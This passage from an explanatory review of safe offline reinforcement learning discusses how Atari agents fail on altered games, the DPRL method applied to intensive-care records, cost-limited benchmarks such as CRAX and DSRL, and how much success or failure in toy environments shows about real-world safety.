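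About 130 people also took part, each playing one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. On average, players did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Even IMPALA, which coped best of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. People always played the altered version last, when they had the most practice, and could keep learning during the test, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed. This may explain part of the human improvement, but not the collapse in the agents' performance.

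The zeros in Kangaroo are weaker evidence than they look. The player is supposed to reach her child, but the agents had concentrated on fighting enemies, and the change removed the enemy monkeys. In the 2024 study, PPO agents scored zero on this version even when they had trained on it from the start, so the remaining points were hard for them to find. Difficulty doesn't explain the drop in Pong, where PPO agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1, while those trained on the original fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when tested on it. Human players in that study scored −12.2 on the altered game, so the agents had fallen to the level of beginners rather than random play.

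In the later *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote the games from scratch to avoid relying on the console's memory. They trained PPO agents on 15 rewritten games, and the agents scored lower on most of the altered versions, including simplified ones. They warn that some changes also alter the goal or the best way to play, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. They also say that a policy trained in one simulator can't be moved directly to another version of the same game, because small software differences are enough to disrupt it.

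There are two good replies to this evidence. The first is that nobody had trained these agents to handle changes, and a method can be a sound way to learn Pong even if the resulting policy works only in Pong. A hospital would train on its own records rather than on a game. The second is that some causes of failure are the same everywhere. Rarely tried actions get overrated because the samples are small, and this will happen with three trials of a treatment just as it does with three trials of a move in Taxi.

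A hospital's patients and equipment change after the records end. Physicians can adapt, but a policy learned from the old records may not, so a policy that outperformed the physicians on those records can later do worse than them. We can learn about a clinic from a toy experiment only if someone has identified why the method succeeded or failed. The score alone doesn't show the reason, because a Pong agent can score 19 by following either the ball or the opponent.

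### Delays, new hardware and missing simulators

In 2019, Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester listed nine challenges of real-world reinforcement learning. A learner may have only fixed logs to train on, or very few samples from the real system. States and actions can have many dimensions, and the system may be only partly observable or change over time. The learner must obey safety constraints, and its reward may be vague or combine several goals. Operators want explanations, decisions have to be fast, and signals may arrive late. Offline tests on Atari include fixed logs and high-dimensional images, but usually leave out most of the other challenges.

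An emulator pauses until the agent chooses an action, while a physical system keeps moving. The robot built by Javed and colleagues takes about 165 milliseconds to turn an image on the screen into a joystick movement, not counting the time a large network takes to choose the action. That is about ten frames of the game, as much warning as an agent needs to obey one of Giacobbe and Kroening's "shallow" safety rules. A last-moment correction that works in the emulator could therefore come too late on the robot.

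Experiments with the same robot show how closely the training data have to match the equipment in use. Agents trained for six hours on each of six games, and the researchers tested every policy on the robot it had learned on and on a second robot of identical design. All six policies did worse on the second robot. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two of the games, agents improved by continuing to learn on the second robot, which a purely offline learner can't do.

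Many published results also depend on settings that researchers chose by running policies in the simulator. Tuning this way is realistic in some applications. For example, the maker of a warehouse robot may have a good simulator and can try out a policy on the robot at low speed. It is most clearly unrealistic in medicine, where testers have neither a reliable simulator nor permission to experiment freely.

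### From a grid-world to intensive care

One group has taken the same idea all the way from a grid-world to medical records. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, developed a method called DPRL, which changes the recorded behaviour only at "decision points" where the data strongly support a change:

1. For each state, calculate the average recorded return, and the average return after each action.
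2. Allow an action if the record contains at least N trials of it in that state and its average is no lower than the average for the state.
3. In states with at least one allowed action, choose the one that leads to the best long-term result.
4. In all other states, defer, which means leaving the decision to whoever normally makes it.

In the earlier example with four actions and a threshold of 10, the state's average value is 2.6. Actions A and D have too few trials, and B's value of 2 is below average, so DPRL always chooses C, for an estimated value of 3.0, the same as SPIBB's. But SPIBB needs the recorded player's action probabilities, which a hospital can't supply for its physicians. DPRL doesn't need them because it can leave the decision to the physician.

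With probability 1 − δ, the loss against the recorded policy is at most

V/(1 − γ) · √[ ln(C/δ) / N ]

where V is the largest possible return and C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N trials. For Taxi, with the discount factor, confidence and allowed loss used earlier for SPIBB, N would have to be about 400,000. SPIBB needed 458 million. The new figure is still far above the threshold of 20 that worked well in the grid-world. With 100 pairs above that threshold, γ = 0.95 and 90% confidence, the formula allows a loss of almost 12 times V. The case for DPRL therefore rests on its experiments, as it does for SPIBB.

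| | Grid-world | Atari | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 100 states, 4 actions | Five games | 29 features per patient, 16 combinations of treatments |
| Recorded player | Simulated expert with known bad habits in a few states | Mixture of good and bad play | Physicians |
| Data for learning | 500 random datasets | 100,000 steps per game | 500 patients |
| Result for each policy | True return | Average of 20 real episodes | Estimated return |

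In the grid-world, DPRL averaged better over the worst 5% of cases than competing methods, including SPIBB and CQL, and had about the same mean. Raising DPRL's threshold made it safer but lowered its mean. SPIBB did noticeably worse when the recorded player's action probabilities were estimated rather than given.

DPRL also did well in the five Atari games, but the evidence there is incomplete. States in a game rarely repeat, so the Atari version looks for similar moments in the record and chooses the action with the best average return among them. It looks for an improvement at a single decision without planning across several, so it is a different algorithm from the grid-world version. The researchers list the best settings separately for each game and method. They also used versions of the games without sticky actions, which may help a method that searches its memory for nearly identical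 moments, as it helped the Brute. It is also unclear how the recorded player behaved. According to the main text, it took the worst action half the time, but according to the appendix, it followed a half-trained agent half the time, which is a much milder flaw.

The medical data come from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records, and cover patients with repeated episodes of low blood pressure. At each decision, a physician chose one of four levels of intravenous fluid and one of four levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. DPRL was the only method with a higher estimated return than the physicians, and it deferred to them more than 95% of the time.

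Deferring so often makes the estimate more believable. The average patient's record contains about 58 decisions, and DPRL makes its own choice in fewer than three of them. If physicians chose the recommended treatment half the time, each recommendation would double the mean squared weight in importance sampling. The mean squared weight would be 8 after three recommendations, but 2⁵⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, for a policy that made its own choice at all 58 decisions. Sharma and colleagues used a more stable estimator than plain importance sampling, but the estimates are still less reliable for policies that defer less often, which makes the comparison between methods less informative.

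Without a simulator, nobody can check whether the higher estimate is right. The estimator uses approximate Q-values and probabilities for the physicians' choices, and the researchers expect both to be imperfect in parts of the data. Testing on 1,000 other patients protects against chance patterns in the training data, but not against information missing from all the records. If physicians noticed frailty but didn't record it, as in the earlier example, the gentler treatment would look bad in both sets of patients, so the test would seem to support the wrong conclusion.

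The hospital also supplied only one dataset. In the grid-world, the experimenters could test the method on 500 datasets to see how badly it did on the unlucky ones, and they knew in which states the expert was wrong. In intensive care, they can't tell whether the decisions that DPRL changed were mistakes. Sharma and colleagues mention a possible silent trial, in which the software makes recommendations that nobody follows. This would show how often physicians disagree with the software and give them a chance to spot absurd advice, but it wouldn't show what happens to patients when someone takes the advice.

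### Benchmarks with a limit on cost

Researchers who want to measure safety directly now often use simulated robots instead of games and limit how much unsafe behaviour is allowed.

| Benchmark | What it provides | What it adds to the games |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Simulated robots that learn by acting | Continuous movement and a separate cost |
| DSRL (2023) | Recorded episodes with a reward and a cost for every step | A way to test offline methods against a budget |
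| CRAX (2026) | Eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with optional camera images | Enough speed for many more repetitions |

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, describe Safety-Gymnasium as the most widely used benchmark for safe continuous control. Its robots have to reach goals without touching hazards, or run without breaking a speed limit. CRAX has similar tasks and some new ones, such as walking under a low ceiling. It runs entirely on a graphics processor and can simulate 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. The full set of experiments took two weeks, and the researchers estimate they would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

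The study compared seven safe learning methods with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows four of the methods on the 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

| Method | How it handles cost | Highest reward among safe methods | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 of 24 | 12% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the price of cost during training | 2 of 24 | 96% |
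| FOCOPS | Restricts each update of the policy | 6 of 24 | 83% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 8 of 24 | 71% |

The safest method rarely earned the highest reward, and the method that won most often exceeded the budget in more than a quarter of the combinations. Results also depend heavily on the settings. On a task where a robot pushes a block, changing one general PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. With three training runs per method, the confidence interval was typically ±40% of the mean score, and with five runs it was ±22%. Many of the Atari results in earlier sections come from three runs or fewer.

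DSRL is closer to the situation of a user who has only recorded data. Haroon and Fleming used 15 of its tasks to test a method that doesn't need per-step costs. A labeller compares short clips and picks the one that looks safer, and a network learns from these choices to score whole episodes. The labeller then judges whether each of 200 random episodes went over budget. If the answers are good enough, the method certifies with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are over budget. A new policy then learns to imitate the selected episodes.

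The learned policies stayed within the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, but the method could certify the data on only four. Where it can't, it reports this and selects cautiously without a guarantee, which is more useful than offering a meaninglessly weak one. On a task where a robot presses buttons, the policy met its budget by achieving almost nothing. Its reward fell to about zero, compared with 7.45 for imitating all the data. The certificate also covers only the training data. The researchers checked the resulting policies against the budget by running them in the simulator, which a hospital couldn't do.

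These benchmarks therefore share several gaps with the games. The designers define the cost, and Haroon and Fleming's experiments also used the benchmark's cost function as the labeller, so the labels contained no human errors of judgement. Some of the costs are as arbitrary as the rules written for Atari. In one CRAX task, for example, a spider-like robot incurs a cost whenever certain feet touch the ground. A limit on average cost also allows regular violations. Where each step in contact with a hazard costs 1, a robot can touch one for 24 steps in every episode and still count as safe. The agents also usually face the same simulated world in training and in the final test.

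### How far a set of tasks can stand for others

A method that works on many tasks is more convincing than one that works on a single grid. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their method met its cost limit in 35 of 38 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of future uses, we could say with 95% confidence that the method would exceed its limit in at most 19% of those uses. But researchers choose benchmark tasks that they can simulate and that current methods have some chance of solving, so the tasks are not a random sample of uses in hospitals, factories and roads.

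The kind of variety matters as well as the number of tasks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes between a new layout, a new mode with different rules or opponents, and an entirely new game. An agent that copes with new layouts may still fail when the rules change. Even a new game may be partly familiar to the agent. The survey cites SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games. Its designers tested it on games it had not learned to play, but its image-processing network had already trained on pictures from some of them.

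Defenders of benchmarks can reply that no set of tests could represent every use, and that disagreement between tasks is informative. For example, FOCOPS did best at navigation and worst at walking forwards, so someone who needs a navigating robot knows which results to look at. This is a good way to use a benchmark, but it only supports a claim about one type of task, which is narrower than the claim that a method is safe in general.

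### Is failure in a toy more informative than success?

Many researchers accept that success in a toy environment proves little, but they argue that failure there is strong evidence against a method. If it can't keep a taxi from making illegal drop-offs, they see no reason to trust it with patients. Leike and colleagues designed their grid-worlds with this reasoning in mind.

Suppose half of all new methods would lower risk in real-world use, and 95% of these good methods pass the toy test, as do 60% of the others. A pass then raises the probability that a method is good from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. Failure is much more informative here because good methods rarely fail the test.

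Now suppose the methods need large networks and a lot of data, and the toy test uses neither. Perhaps only 50% of the good methods pass, along with 40% of the others. The test is then weak evidence either way, since a pass raises the probability that a method is good only to 56%, and a failure lowers it only to 45%.

Testers can reject methods built for scale too soon. On Taxi, the total variation limit did worse than rerouting with little data but better with a lot, so a tester with only small datasets would have wrongly ruled it out. The 2026 survey describes AtariBench, in which large general-purpose models that process images and text play 20 Atari games in 30-second windows. Small PPO agents trained for the games came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. But the survey notes that response time and the amount of context a model can use change the task, so a low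 score may reflect the test set-up more than the model's judgement.

A failure on a toy benchmark can also come from bad settings or from a failure to learn anything. In CRAX, three safe methods looked weak at pushing a block because one PPO setting was poorly chosen. When the agents had to learn from camera images, none of the methods tested, including ordinary PPO, learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. The images were too difficult for the agents, so those runs aren't evidence that the safety methods are unsound.

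Failure in a toy environment is strongest as evidence when the environment contains everything the method needs and the cause of the failure is known. The counterexample to the soft version of SPIBB meets both conditions. It disproves a step in a general proof, and more data or a larger network can't repair that step. When a method fails in an experiment, a tester can vary the amount of data and the size of the network. If failures become rare as both grow, the original test was probably too small for the method. If failures persist, the method probably has a fault that would also affect a larger system.
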